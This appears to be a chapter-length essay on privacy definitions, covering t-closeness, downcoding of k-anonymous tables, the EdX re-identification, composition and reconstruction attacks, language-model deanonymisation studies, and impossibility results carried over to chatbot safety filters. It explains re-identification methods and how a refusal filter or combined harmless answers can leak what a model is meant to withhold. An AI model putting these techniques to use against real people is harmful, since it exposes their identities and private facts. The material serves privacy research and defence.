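Their replacement compares each group with the whole table. A table has *t-closeness* if, in every group, the distribution of the sensitive attribute is within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. If all diagnoses count as equally different from each other, the distance is

½ Σ_s | p(s) − q(s) |,

where p(s) is the share of the group with diagnosis s and q(s) is the share of the whole table. Four of the hospital's six patients have diabetes, one has flu and one has asthma. In the first published version, each group is at a distance of 1/3 from these proportions. In the version grouped by sex, the distance is 1/6, so that table would pass with t = 0.2 and the first would not. The group with equal numbers of positive and negative virus tests is at a distance of 0.49.

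To account for how similar values are, Li and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which treats probability as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. The closer two values are, the less work it takes to move earth between them. In a table with salaries from 3,000 to 11,000, a group with salaries of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 has a distance of 0.375 from the whole table, while a group with salaries of 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000 has a distance of 0.167. Both groups have three distinct salaries, but the first reveals that its members earn little.

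Li and colleagues designed t-closeness to limit what a reader learns by finding a person's group, beyond what the overall proportions of each disease reveal. They accept that a reader may already learn a lot from those proportions, because they make the data useful. This resembles a semantic definition whose baseline is a reader who has seen only the overall proportions. However, the publisher checks only the distance between a group's distribution of diseases and the overall one, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between this distance and what a reader learns is unclear. A rise from 1% to 11% counts the same as a rise from 40% to 50%, although the first makes a diagnosis eleven times as likely. They also note that t-closeness does not stop a reader from finding a person's record, and suggest using it together with k-anonymity.

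### Downcoding

Both repairs require the publisher to separate sensitive attributes from the quasi-identifier. A cautious publisher could instead treat every attribute as part of the quasi-identifier, so that each complete record matches at least k−1 others. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness then add nothing to k-anonymity, and attacks that use the quasi-identifier to discover a separate sensitive attribute no longer apply. In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) observes that both sides of the debate over k-anonymity had not examined the assumption that this would give meaningful protection. Cohen then shows that it can fail, using an attack called *downcoding* that reverses the generalisation.

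A table of four people is enough to show the idea. The publisher uses k = 2 and hides as little as possible.

| Person | Old | Rich | Old, as published | Rich, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | * |
| B | No | No | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | * |
| D | No | No | No | No |

The records of the two old people, A and C, match each other, and so do the other two, so the published table is 2-anonymous. But the asterisks reveal whether A and C differ in wealth. If both had been rich, or neither, their records would have matched without asterisks, and a program that hides no more than it must would have published the values. Exactly one of them is therefore rich. A reader who knows how the program works can list all four original records: one person who is old and rich, one who is old and not rich, and two who are neither. The first two records are unique, so the reader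 has undone the 2-anonymity without any outside information about these people.

Hiding more values does not necessarily help. The program could instead have paired A with B and C with D. That version hides six of the eight values and is also minimal, meaning the program could not reveal another value without breaking a match. By the same reasoning, the reader learns that one person in the first pair is old and one is rich, and that one person in the second pair is old. The reader is left unsure only whether the old person in the first pair is also the rich one.

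The hospital's first table leaks information in a similar way, though less of it. If readers know that the hospital suppresses sex only where it has to, they can infer from the asterisks that each group contains at least one man and one woman.

Cohen's general result has three conditions. The program must be *hierarchical*, meaning it generalises along a fixed scheme, such as from city to country to continent. It must be *minimal*, meaning it could not make any record more specific without breaking k-anonymity or departing from the scheme. The data must have a suitable distribution, with many attributes compared with the logarithm of the number of records. Cohen proves that for every k there are distributions and schemes for which every minimal hierarchical program is vulnerable. The attacker knows k, the number of records, the scheme and the distribution of the data, but nothing about particular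 people.

One such distribution consists of clusters. With k = 10, a cluster might contain nine people who are close to its average on every attribute, and a tenth who is far from the average on about half of the attributes and close to it on the rest. To make the ten records match, the program must publish a wide range for each attribute on which the tenth person is unusual. Because the program is minimal, it publishes a narrow range for every other attribute. The pattern of wide and narrow ranges therefore reveals which of the tenth person's attributes are unusual. With data of this kind, the attack almost always works on a fixed share of the records, and it narrows down at least three-eighths of the attributes in each. Cohen also gives a more artificial distribution, for which the attacker can recover every attribute of every record with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

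These proofs show that vulnerable data can exist, but not that a typical hospital table is vulnerable. Cohen did not test the attack on real anonymisation software, knows of no package that guarantees minimal output, and leaves open which real datasets would be at risk. Cohen answers the objection that the examples are contrived by arguing that analysts design generalisation schemes to fit their data, and that an analyst who looked for clusters of about k records could easily create the conditions for the attack. Even without such an analyst, the proofs refute the claim that k-anonymity protects people whatever the data look like.

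### The case for de-identification

Many specialists who prepare data for release accept that k-anonymity falls short of the standards of cryptography, but argue that it works in practice. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, collected the known attacks to see whether they justified the alarm about re-identification. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a later paper on research with medical notes, reports that there had been only six known attacks on health data, mostly demonstrations by researchers. Only one of them targeted data that met an existing standard, and it re-identified 0.013% of people, or about one in 7,700.

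Defenders of de-identification concluded that its famous failures, such as the identification of Netflix customers from their film ratings, resulted from poorly prepared data. In ITIF's *Setting the Record Straight* (2014), Ontario's privacy commissioner Ann Cavoukian and the policy analyst Daniel Castro argue that de-identification protects people when experts implement it properly. Daniel Barth-Jones, quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared de-identification to door locks and seatbelts, which people value even though neither offers complete protection.

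The comparison with seatbelts is partly fair. If the insurance commission's table had been k-anonymous on birth date, ZIP code and sex, the voter list alone would not have identified the governor's record. But accident statistics show how much seatbelts help, whereas a blackmailer who re-identifies a patient has no reason to report it. A count of published attacks is therefore weak evidence about how many succeed. In CITP's *No silver bullet*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Edward Felten dismissed Cavoukian and Castro's attempts to quantify the method's success as unscientific. El Emam and Arbuckle responded in *De-Identification*, defending the method as a key to sharing data responsibly. The defenders also have a stake in the outcome. In *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics, and all four researchers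 who wrote the review do consulting work on de-identification.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a failure. In testimony to a US health advisory group, El Emam (2015) defined a de-identified dataset as one where an adversary is very unlikely to assign the correct identity to a record. By this definition, a group of a thousand people who all have the same diagnosis counts as de-identified, because nobody can tell which record belongs to whom. But a member who wants to keep the diagnosis private isn't protected, since anyone who knows they are in the group can infer it.

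### The EdX records

One practical test of the defenders' argument is whether data that experts prepared according to the rules could still expose people. Cohen found such a case in the records of students who took online courses from Harvard and MIT on the platform EdX. The universities published the records of 476,532 students in 16 courses. They chose k = 5 to comply with FERPA, the US law on educational records, and also made final grades 2-diverse. Their lawyers guided the work, and Harvard professors with expertise in privacy and statistics oversaw it and documented a low probability of re-identification.

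The team protected 17 quasi-identifiers separately. One was the list of courses a student had enrolled in. Each of the other 16 combined enrolment in a single course with the number of forum posts there and the student's sex, birth year and country. Cohen counted how many students were unique to outsiders with different kinds of knowledge. Many students had not reported their sex, birth year or education, so a record that looks unique might also match a student with missing details. The last column counts only students who are unique whatever the missing values are.

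| What the outsider knows | Unique students | Unique whatever the missing values |
|---|---|---|
| List of courses | 245 | 245 |
| All 17 quasi-identifiers combined | 33,925 | 9,125 |
| Sex, birth year, country and list of courses, as an acquaintance might | 31,797 | 7,108 |
| Number of forum posts in every course, as a classmate might | 120 | 120 |
| Certificates earned, sex, birth year, country and education, as an employer might | 5,542 | 732 |

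No student should have been unique by list of courses, because the team had meant to prevent that. Cohen suspects that the order of the steps caused the problem. The team first made the lists of courses 5-anonymous and then deleted some records to protect the other quasi-identifiers, which could leave fewer than five students in a group that had been large enough.

The team never claimed to protect the combination of all 17 quasi-identifiers. Cohen argues that it should have justified leaving the combination unprotected, since it had accepted that each attribute in them might be public. Twenty students had enrolled in all 16 courses. Any of them could have counted everyone's forum posts and used the totals to learn the ages and grades of the 120 classmates whose totals were unique.

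The team had also left course certificates and level of education out of its quasi-identifiers, although many people list both on LinkedIn. EdX and LinkedIn were working together to let students add verified certificates to their profiles. Cohen picked 135 students who could be singled out by their certificates and at most one other detail. After buying a month's LinkedIn subscription for $119.95, Cohen searched for them by hand and re-identified three. Each had failed to complete at least one course, a fact that an employer could not have learned from their profile.

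Cohen is roughly 90–95% confident in these matches. An ethics board had told Cohen not to contact the students, so nobody confirmed the matches. Three of 135 is not a rate for the whole dataset, because Cohen had chosen students who were easy to identify. However, the cheap subscription showed only some profiles, and a determined searcher could have paid for more. Harvard and MIT responded by replacing the data with a heavily redacted version.

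The case is a counterexample to the claim that only badly prepared data fail, and to Cavoukian and Castro's earlier claim that re-identification takes a highly skilled expert. It does not establish that most k-anonymous releases are dangerous, but it shows that experts can misjudge what outsiders know, and the defence relies on that judgement.

The defenders also argue that the law requires less than cryptographers do. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers only means of identification that someone is "reasonably likely" to use. FERPA covers only identification by outsiders without personal knowledge of the circumstances. The LinkedIn search is hard to dismiss on either ground, because it was cheap and didn't depend on knowing anyone personally.

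Cohen also makes a theoretical argument about the GDPR. Cohen and Kobbi Nissim had earlier proposed a mathematical test of "singling out", one of the things anonymous data should not allow. A method fails if its output lets someone write a description that fits exactly one record and is so specific that it would probably fit nobody else in the population. The pattern of wide and narrow ranges in the cluster example is such a description. Cohen concludes that minimal hierarchical programs do not legally anonymise data under the GDPR. This conclusion is a scholarly reading of the regulation and depends on the same conditions as downcoding.

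### Three tests for a definition of privacy

Cohen uses these results to argue that k-anonymity lacks three properties that any worthwhile definition of privacy should have. The first is robustness to post-processing, which means that no calculation on the published output alone should weaken the protection. Downcoding is such a calculation. EdX shows a different weakness. Deleting records from a published 5-anonymous table can leave a table that is no longer 5-anonymous. Because the deletion gives readers no new information about anyone, Cohen calls this a flaw in the definition more than a breach of privacy.

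The second property is composition. Two private releases should still be private together, even if the protection is somewhat weaker. The EdX team protected each course separately, and the combination identified thousands of students. The same can happen when two hospitals that treated the same patient each publish a k-anonymous table.

Third, the protection should not depend on unstated assumptions about the data. Cohen's proofs show that k-anonymity does depend on them, since the same program may protect people in one dataset and expose them in another.

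These failures share a cause. K-anonymity constrains the published table but not the procedure that produced it or what the reader knows. Suppose a different program always hides old people's wealth, regardless of its value. Given the same four people, it would publish the same table as the minimal program, with the same two asterisks, but the asterisks would reveal nothing about who is rich. As with Camille's program, a test of the output alone cannot detect the difference.

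A filter on a language model can leak for the same reason. If it blocks answers that would confirm a dangerous guess but lets the model say when a guess is wrong, the user can infer from a refusal that the guess was right. The refusal contains no harmful content, and the same words would confirm nothing if the filter refused every question of that kind.

k-anonymity also ignores what the reader knows. To a stranger, the hospital's first table is a list of six anonymous patients, while patient 2's neighbour can read her diagnosis from it.

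## How harmless releases combine with each other and with outside knowledge

The neighbour in that example knew patient 2's age and address. A reader can also get the missing knowledge from a second published table, even if both publishers followed the rules. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagine a woman called Alice whose employer knows that she is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and recently visited two hospitals. One hospital publishes a 4-anonymous table and the other a 6-anonymous table, and Alice fits one group in each.

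| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Group that Alice fits | ZIP code 130**, under 30 | ZIP code 130**, under 35 |
| Records in the group | 4 | 6 |
| Conditions | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (two records) | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (two records), cancer (two records) |

From the first table alone, the employer would put the chance that Alice has AIDS at one in four, and from the second alone, at one in six. But if she went to both hospitals with the same illness, it must be AIDS, because that is the only condition that appears in both of her groups. The groups contain three and four different conditions, so each would pass the simplest version of ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 3, but that test doesn't prevent two groups from having only one condition in common.

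To measure how often this happens, Ganta and colleagues used two census databases, Adult with 30,162 people and IPUMS with 70,187. From each, they drew two subsets that shared 5,000 people and anonymised each subset separately. The sensitive attribute was occupation instead of diagnosis. With k = 5, combining the two anonymised subsets left only one possible occupation for about 12% of the shared people in Adult and about 60% in IPUMS. It left four or fewer for more than 60% in Adult and about 95% in IPUMS.

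IPUMS lists 247 occupations and Adult only 14. A large group in Adult may therefore contain nearly all 14, so comparing two such groups rules out few occupations. Hospital records may be closer to IPUMS, since the diagnosis codes of the time ran from 1 to 999.

The experiments favour the attacker in two ways. Ganta and colleagues assumed that the attacker can always find a person's group, but for one of the anonymisation methods a simple rule found the right group only about 70% of the time. People who appeared in both subsets also had the same occupation in each, because both subsets came from one database. In practice, two hospitals may record different diagnoses for the same patient.

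Larger groups reduce the exposure but make the data much less useful. In the IPUMS data with k = 10, groups averaged 45 records under k-anonymity. Adding ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 5 raised the average to about 450, and adding t-closeness with t = 0.4 raised it to about 1,300, yet many people were still exposed. Ganta and colleagues do not call this a flaw in the rules, which were not designed for independent releases. But a hospital that wanted to prevent the problem would have to know about every other table on its patients, including those not yet published.

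### Two random digits

A stricter test of each table would not solve the problem in general, as a small example shows. Let x be a secret digit from 0 to 9. One office picks a digit r at random and publishes it. A second office, which also knows r, publishes s, the last digit of r + x:

s = (r + x) mod 10.

If x is 7 and r is 5, the second office publishes 2.

The first number has nothing to do with x. The second also reveals nothing by itself, because for every possible x exactly one value of r produces the published s. The probability of seeing s is therefore 1/10 whatever x is, and Bayes' rule gives

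b′(x | s) = (1/10) · b(x) / ( Σ_z (1/10) · b(z) ) = b(x).

The posterior equals the prior, so someone who sees only s learns nothing about x, but anyone who sees both numbers can find x exactly by subtracting: 2 − 5 = −3, which is 7 modulo 10.

No test of single releases can prevent this, because each number is a random digit, and a test that rejected either would have to reject random digits in general. A semantic definition that considers one release at a time also fails, since neither release changes anyone's beliefs by itself. To catch the problem, the definition must count r as part of what the recipient may already know when s comes out.

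How the numbers were produced also matters. If the second office had added x to a fresh random digit, the two published numbers would have revealed nothing about x, even together. Differential privacy limits what several releases reveal together, but its standard bounds hold only if each release uses fresh randomness.

Real publishers do not normally coordinate like this, and the example proves only that harmless releases can combine into a complete disclosure. How often this happens in practice depends on the data and on what else people can find out.

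### Film ratings as identifiers

Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a data-mining contest. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew a little about a subscriber's viewing could usually find that person's record. Two to eight ratings were enough, and some of them could be wrong and the dates two weeks off.

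A single rating identifies almost nobody, because hundreds of subscribers gave a similar rating to all but the rarest films, but a few ratings together can identify someone. Suppose that 1% of subscribers gave a certain film about the same rating at about the same time. An attacker who knows one such rating has 5,000 candidates. A second rating reduces them to 50, and a third to fewer than one on average, if the ratings are unrelated. Real tastes overlap, so the attacker may need a few more ratings. But most subscribers had rated such an unusual combination of films that no other record in the data was similar to theirs.

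The attack scores every record by how well it fits what the attacker knows, and picks the best match if it is convincing. Narayanan and Shmatikov used public film reviews on the Internet Movie Database as their outside knowledge. They found the Netflix records of known users, which included films those users had not discussed publicly. Some of these films suggested the users' political views.

It is hard to see which columns a careful publisher should have protected, although defenders of de-identification blamed this case on poor preparation. Any film could be a quasi-identifier. If a colleague knows that someone disliked a certain documentary, that rating helps identify this person and perhaps nobody else. The publisher could blur every rating until each record matched several others, but the data would then be useless for predicting what people like. Smaller changes would not have stopped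 the attack, because it tolerates altered ratings just as it tolerates mistakes in the attacker's own knowledge.

### Rebuilding a database from counts

Publishing only statistics avoids the problem of matching individual records, but statistics can combine too. Suppose a clinic has four patients, A, B, C and D, and publishes how many people in each group of three have a certain disease:

- A, B and C: 2
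- A, B and D: 1
- A, C and D: 2
- B, C and D: 1

None of these counts on its own reveals whether any particular patient is ill. But each patient belongs to three of the four groups, so the counts add up to three times the number of ill patients. The total is 6, so two patients are ill. The group of A, B and C includes both, so D is healthy. Comparing the other three counts with the number of ill patients in the same way shows that A and C are ill and B is healthy.

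A clinic can't prevent this by making its counts slightly wrong if it publishes many of them, as Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003. Suppose the clinic publishes a count for every possible group of its patients, and each count is wrong by at most E. The attacker looks for any list of ill and healthy patients that fits all the published counts to within E.

Let m be the number of ill patients whom the attacker's list shows as healthy. In the group of exactly these patients, the true count of ill people is m, and the count from the attacker's list is 0. Both must be within E of the published count, so m is at most 2E. By the same argument, the list shows at most 2E healthy patients as ill. The list is therefore wrong about at most 4E patients. With 1,000 patients and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right.

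Nobody could publish a count for every possible group drawn from 1,000 people, because there are 2^1000 such groups. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that far fewer counts are enough to reconstruct nearly all the data if the errors are small compared with the square root of the number of people. For 1,000 patients, the square root is about 32. The number of counts needed grows only as a power of the number of people. An attacker who can query a database many times is more likely to collect enough overlapping counts than one who has only a few printed tables. In either case, the clinic cannot find the problem by checking each count separately.

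### Text without names

These attacks need data in columns, such as films and dates. Until recently, people who wrote online under a pseudonym had some protection, because identifying them took a skilled investigator hours of reading. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could do this work. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. A model with web search then correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

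In a larger test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Language models summarised what people had written and compared the most similar candidates. When the researchers set the confidence threshold high enough that 99% of the program's guesses were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An adapted version of the Netflix method, which used a fixed list of 332 attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

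Another of their experiments shows how harmless remarks accumulate. The researchers split the posts of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two halves, one from a general film community and one from more specialised communities, then tried to match the halves. With 90% of its guesses correct, the program matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

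Lermen and colleagues warn that the Hacker News profiles were easier to identify than average, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. Every target in the matching tests also had a true match among the candidates. In real use many would not, and more of the program's guesses would be wrong. Lermen and colleagues think the models mainly make the search cheap enough to run on many people, and do not claim that the models notice anything a good investigator would miss.

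Publishers of interviews, emails and court documents usually rely on redaction, the removal of names and other identifying details. In *Contrastive Privacy*, Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026) tested four common redaction tools on 1,841 emails that mentioned Ken Lay, the chairman of the energy company Enron. They used a language model to compare a redacted email with two versions of another email about Lay, one redacted and one not. If the first email was closer in meaning to the unredacted version, it had probably kept some trace of him. All four tools left such traces, even when they removed everything they had flagged. In the worst cases for three of the tools, Lay's name was still in the text. In the worst case for the fourth, Google's Cloud DLP, his name was gone but identifying facts remained. The researchers measured only similarity in meaning and did not test whether readers could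 recognise Lay.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether language models could identify people from anonymized interviews. So that they would know the right answers, they chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. A language model wrote a fictional interview with each person, based on facts from those pages, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. They then told 15 configurations of language models, most with web search, to identify each person. The five best identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models that anyone can download identified 15% to 28% without search, from what they had learned in training.

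The researchers next took 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified, and used a standard program to mask any remaining names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the subject of 85.3% of these interviews. The program had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a job description together with a project and a period of years. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, lowering the average success rate on the sample from 75.1% to 34.2%. However, some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

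These rates do not apply to people in general. Everyone in the study had public pages about their work, and the sample of 143 excluded the interviews on which every model had failed. Wen and Li used a different procedure on 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks, but they had no list of true identities to check the matches against.

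A publisher could look for such weaknesses before releasing a text. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) suggests that redaction include running models that try to identify people. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of successful attacks to mark risky passages. Removing those passages changed 2.64% of the characters and lowered the average attack success rate to 35.1%, compared with 62.0% after masking names. Testing a text with simulated attacks is closer to a semantic definition than checking it against a list of forbidden details, because it tests what a recipient can infer. But it covers only the attackers that the publisher thought to simulate. A text that passes also stays public, so its subject may become identifiable later as models improve and new information about them appears online.

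Wen and Li also told the models not to identify anyone. Many then withheld the name, but 58% of the answers that withheld it still described the person in detail. One answer would have passed a check for names, yet it described a research fellow in biochemical engineering at two named institutions, which gives a reader most of what they would need to search for the name.

### From tables to technical answers

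The same difficulty arises for dangerous technical information. Glukhov and colleagues observe that a recipient who knows enough can combine permitted answers into a forbidden one. A filter could judge every answer correctly and still miss this, just as checking each hospital's table separately misses the disclosure about Alice.

Governments have long had a similar problem with secrets. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the Obama administration's rules for classifying information, lets US officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that the separate items do not. Disclosing the compilation must also be likely enough to damage national security to meet the usual standard for classification. The rule resembles a semantic definition whose baseline is a reader who already has the separate items.

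Specialists have disagreed about whether such rules make sense. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article about an earlier order, argues that officials should not classify a compilation if the compiler merely gathered and arranged public items, because an adversary could do the same. It also argues that releasing any number of unclassified items does no damage, since each release does zero damage by definition and zeros add up to zero. The two random digits are a counterexample, because together they reveal x completely even though neither reveals anything about it alone.

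The chapter argues more convincingly that a secret cannot consist entirely of public parts. If the whole must stay secret, officials have to withhold at least one part. In the digits example, they could withhold either r or s. In a 1959 bulletin, the US Atomic Energy Commission applied this idea to production records that each covered only a small quantity of material. It told officials to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out a sensitive total from the rest.

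For a chatbot, this would mean refusing some questions whose answers are harmless by themselves, even when the person asking needs only that one answer. The provider would also have to decide where to stop. The chapter describes a hypothetical rule under which the location of one missile silo is public but the locations of all 500 are secret, and raises the question of how an official should treat a list of 23, or of 498. A provider has less information than the official, who has the list, because the user assembles the answers elsewhere, perhaps with material from other sources.

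However, combining technical answers is harder than combining tables. Alice's employer only had to find the condition that appeared in both groups, and each row was a fact. In the experiments with census data, each further table could shorten the list of possible occupations but never lengthen it. Someone with technical answers has to decide which matter, notice what is missing and recognise mistakes. If a task depends on ten answers, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time, and a novice may not know which to distrust.

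*Classification of Compilations of Information* makes a related distinction between compilations that a clerk could prepare and those to which an expert has added judgement, and objects only to classifying the first kind. By that standard, much of the danger in a set of technical answers may come from the person who selects and corrects them. An expert could do more with the answers than a novice could, but also has less need of a chatbot.

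Language models may weaken this protection by supplying some of the expertise. They have already supplied it for identifying people, which used to take a skilled investigator. But identifying people consists of reading and matching text, while making a weapon or a poison also takes materials and practical skill, so the results for pseudonymous accounts do not show how much a model would help a novice make one. If the chatbot combines the pieces, the result appears in its answer, where a content rule might catch it, but if the user combines them, the provider has no further output to check.

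## Why no useful system can promise that nothing harmful is learned

A publisher who cannot check every combination might instead promise that, whatever else readers know, they will learn nothing about any person from the release that they could not have learned without it. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed this goal for statistical databases in 1977. It is a semantic definition whose baseline is a reader without access to the database, and it resembles the standard Goldwasser and Micali later set for encryption.

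In *Differential Privacy for Statistics* (2009), Dwork and Smith recall that the group behind differential privacy began working towards a similar goal in 2002, unaware of Dalenius's paper. The group could not prove that any method met this goal once they allowed the adversary arbitrary outside knowledge. In 2006, Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet it.

### The height example

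Dwork gives an example in which people's exact heights are private, but a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An adversary knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If the published average is 66 inches, the adversary can work out that she is 64 inches tall. An adversary who knew only the comparison, and could not find the average elsewhere, would know much less about her height.

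The adversary would learn Terry Gross's height even if the publisher deleted her record or never had one. Blurring the average slightly would not help much either, because an average that is off by a tenth of an inch would still give her height to within a tenth of an inch.

### A secret locked with useful answers

*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) generalises the example to almost any kind of secret. The paper calls a release *useful* if it answers questions about the data that readers could not have answered in advance. The answers form a string of zeros and ones, w. A system that publishes nothing, or only random noise, meets Dalenius's goal but is not useful in this sense.

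A *breach* is any string y that a chosen test accepts as a private fact about the database, such as a patient's diagnosis. The test must meet two conditions. First, someone who knows only what kind of database it is must rarely be able to guess a breach, because otherwise there would be no privacy to protect. Second, someone who has the whole database must be able to find a breach, because otherwise the publisher could safely release everything.

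The proof constructs a piece of outside knowledge that is useless without the release:

1. Someone who can see the database picks a secret, y. Suppose it is a diagnosis with the code 1011.
2. They work out w, the useful answers that readers will get from the release. With a *randomness extractor*, a procedure that turns a long and partly predictable string into a short one that looks random, they convert w into a key r as long as the secret. Suppose r is 0110.
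3. They compare y and r digit by digit, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree. The result is 1101. This locked secret, together with the settings of the extractor, is the auxiliary information.
4. A reader who has only the auxiliary information cannot compute r. All 16 possible keys are about equally likely, and each would turn 1101 into a different secret.
5. A reader who also has the release knows w and can compute r. Comparing 1101 with 0110 in the same way gives 1011, the diagnosis.

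Cryptographers call this kind of lock a one-time pad. The two random digits worked the same way, but here the useful content of the release replaces the first digit.

The theorem puts numbers on the difference between the two readers. Let ℓ be the length of the secret in bits, and γ the chance that the database contains no secret of that length. Let μ be the highest chance of producing a breach from the release without auxiliary information, and let ε measure how far the key is from perfectly random. The reader with both pieces succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − γ, and the reader with only the auxiliary information with a probability of at most

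μ + ε + 2^(−ℓ).

If γ and μ are 1%, ε is 0.1% and ℓ is 10, these probabilities are 99% and about 1.2%.

The useful answers must also be unpredictable enough to produce a key. Dwork and Naor measure unpredictability by *min-entropy*, which is −log₂ p bits if the most likely value of w has probability p. They require at least 3ℓ + 2 log₂(1/ε) bits, or about 50 in this example. A table of 25 unrelated counts, each with four equally likely values, would be enough, but the answer to a single yes-or-no question would not.

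Dwork and Naor write that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Adding noise to the answers does not avoid the result as long as most of them stay correct. Dwork and Naor handle this case with a *fuzzy extractor*, which produces the same key from slightly different answers but needs more unpredictability to start with. The attack also doesn't take much computation if the secret is easy to find in the database.

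### Why encryption escapes

Encryption can meet nearly the same standard because the intended reader has a decryption key and the adversary, an eavesdropper, does not. The eavesdropper is supposed to learn nothing useful from an encrypted message, so nobody can predict useful information that the eavesdropper will learn from it and use that information to lock a secret.

A statistical database has no such separation, because the analyst and the adversary read the same tables and may be the same person. The publisher could encrypt the tables and give keys only to trusted analysts, but Dalenius's goal would still fail for each analyst with a key.

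### From databases to language models

Dwork and Naor's proof does not cover language models, but their argument can be extended to them. Suppose a provider promises that no user will become more able to do harm by using its model. A thief knows that the combination of a safe is the year an obscure treaty was signed, and asks the model for the year. No sensible content rule would forbid the answer, but the thief can now open the safe. Removing dangerous material from the training data would not prevent this, because the safe's owner need not appear in that data, just as Terry Gross need not appear in the database.

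The general version replaces the useful statistics with the model's answers to harmless questions, and the diagnosis with the information that a harmful plan still lacks. If the answers contain enough information that users could not have predicted, someone could have outside knowledge that, combined with the answers, reveals what the plan lacks. Therefore, no one can guarantee that users will learn nothing harmful from a useful model.

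This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The model must tell the user something they could not have found otherwise. If the treaty is in every encyclopedia, the model saves the thief only a few minutes. A lack of information must also be what prevents the harm, since no answer helps a would-be poisoner who has the knowledge but cannot obtain the poison. The provider must be unable to distinguish the thief from a history student. Finally, the promise must cover every user, whatever they know, and allow no increase in ability.

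The version with a locked secret has another weakness. Whoever locks the missing information already has it and could hand it over without using the model. The thief's case avoids this problem because nobody had to arrange it.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result that does not rely on outside knowledge. It models a defender and an attacker with directly opposed interests, and an AI whose advice both can read. Both players know the rules but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. For almost all such games, finding a best strategy from scratch is hard, but anyone who knows the defender's can calculate the attacker's by solving linear equations. Advice that always lets the defender find her best strategy therefore always lets the attacker find his. The proof assumes that the attacker has at least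 as much computing power as the defender, that the AI cannot tell them apart, and that the defender has no secret decryption key.

However, Mattsson and colleagues describe a game in which public advice helps only the defender. The game has four equally likely situations. In two of them, only the defender would benefit from knowing which one it is, and in the other two, only the attacker would. An AI that identifies the first two but does not distinguish between the others raises the defender's expected score from 1/2 to 3/4, at the attacker's expense. If it identified all four, the defender's score would stay at 1/2. So a useful adviser can avoid helping an attacker in a sufficiently simple world. The attacker in this game has one aim and knows only the rules and the odds, whereas chatbot users have many aims and much other knowledge.

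### Is the outside knowledge contrived?

Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived", and Dwork and Smith concede the same about the height example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) object in *Inferential or Differential* that the outside knowledge in such examples may already reveal something private. Anyone who hears that a person takes HIV tests ten times as often as average has learned something private, even without knowing the average. Wang and colleagues conclude that the theorem's practical meaning is unclear.

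Their objection weakens the height story more than it weakens the proof, because the outside knowledge in the proof looks like random digits and reveals almost nothing on its own. But few people will come across random digits that happen to fit a hospital's statistics. The theorem shows that a disclosure is possible but doesn't estimate how often disclosures happen.

One reply is that ordinary outside knowledge can have the same effect. Dwork and Smith point to the attacks on medical records and on the Netflix ratings, which used records of individuals. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which statistics also affect a particular person. An insurer uses a medical database to learn how often smokers and non-smokers develop lung disease, then adjusts Bob's premium. The insurer only needs to know that Bob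 smokes, and Bob may not even be in the database. That knowledge isn't contrived, and measuring the risks of smoking is a normal purpose of medical research. Outside knowledge about a harmful plan can be just as ordinary, as with the would-be poisoner who lacks a single fact.

### Promises against a limited adversary

A publisher can also accept the theorem and promise protection only against adversaries who are likely to exist. The GDPR's test for identifiability takes this approach, covering only means of identification that are "reasonably likely" to be used.

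The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, explain how to apply this test. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. Assessors should consider the cost and time that identification would take, what other information is available and how technology is likely to develop. They should do this separately for each party that might receive the data, so the same patient records can be personal data for a hospital and anonymous for an independent research institute.

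The board's list of possible adversaries includes neighbours, investigative journalists, rogue employees, foreign intelligence agencies and cybercriminals. A publisher may generally assume that people obey the law unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as earlier break-ins at similar companies. The board also warns against relying on an adversary's lack of motive, and recommends repeating the assessment periodically because identification tends to become easier over time. Under such a test, a voter list would count as a likely means of identification, but a secret locked with one particular table probably would not.

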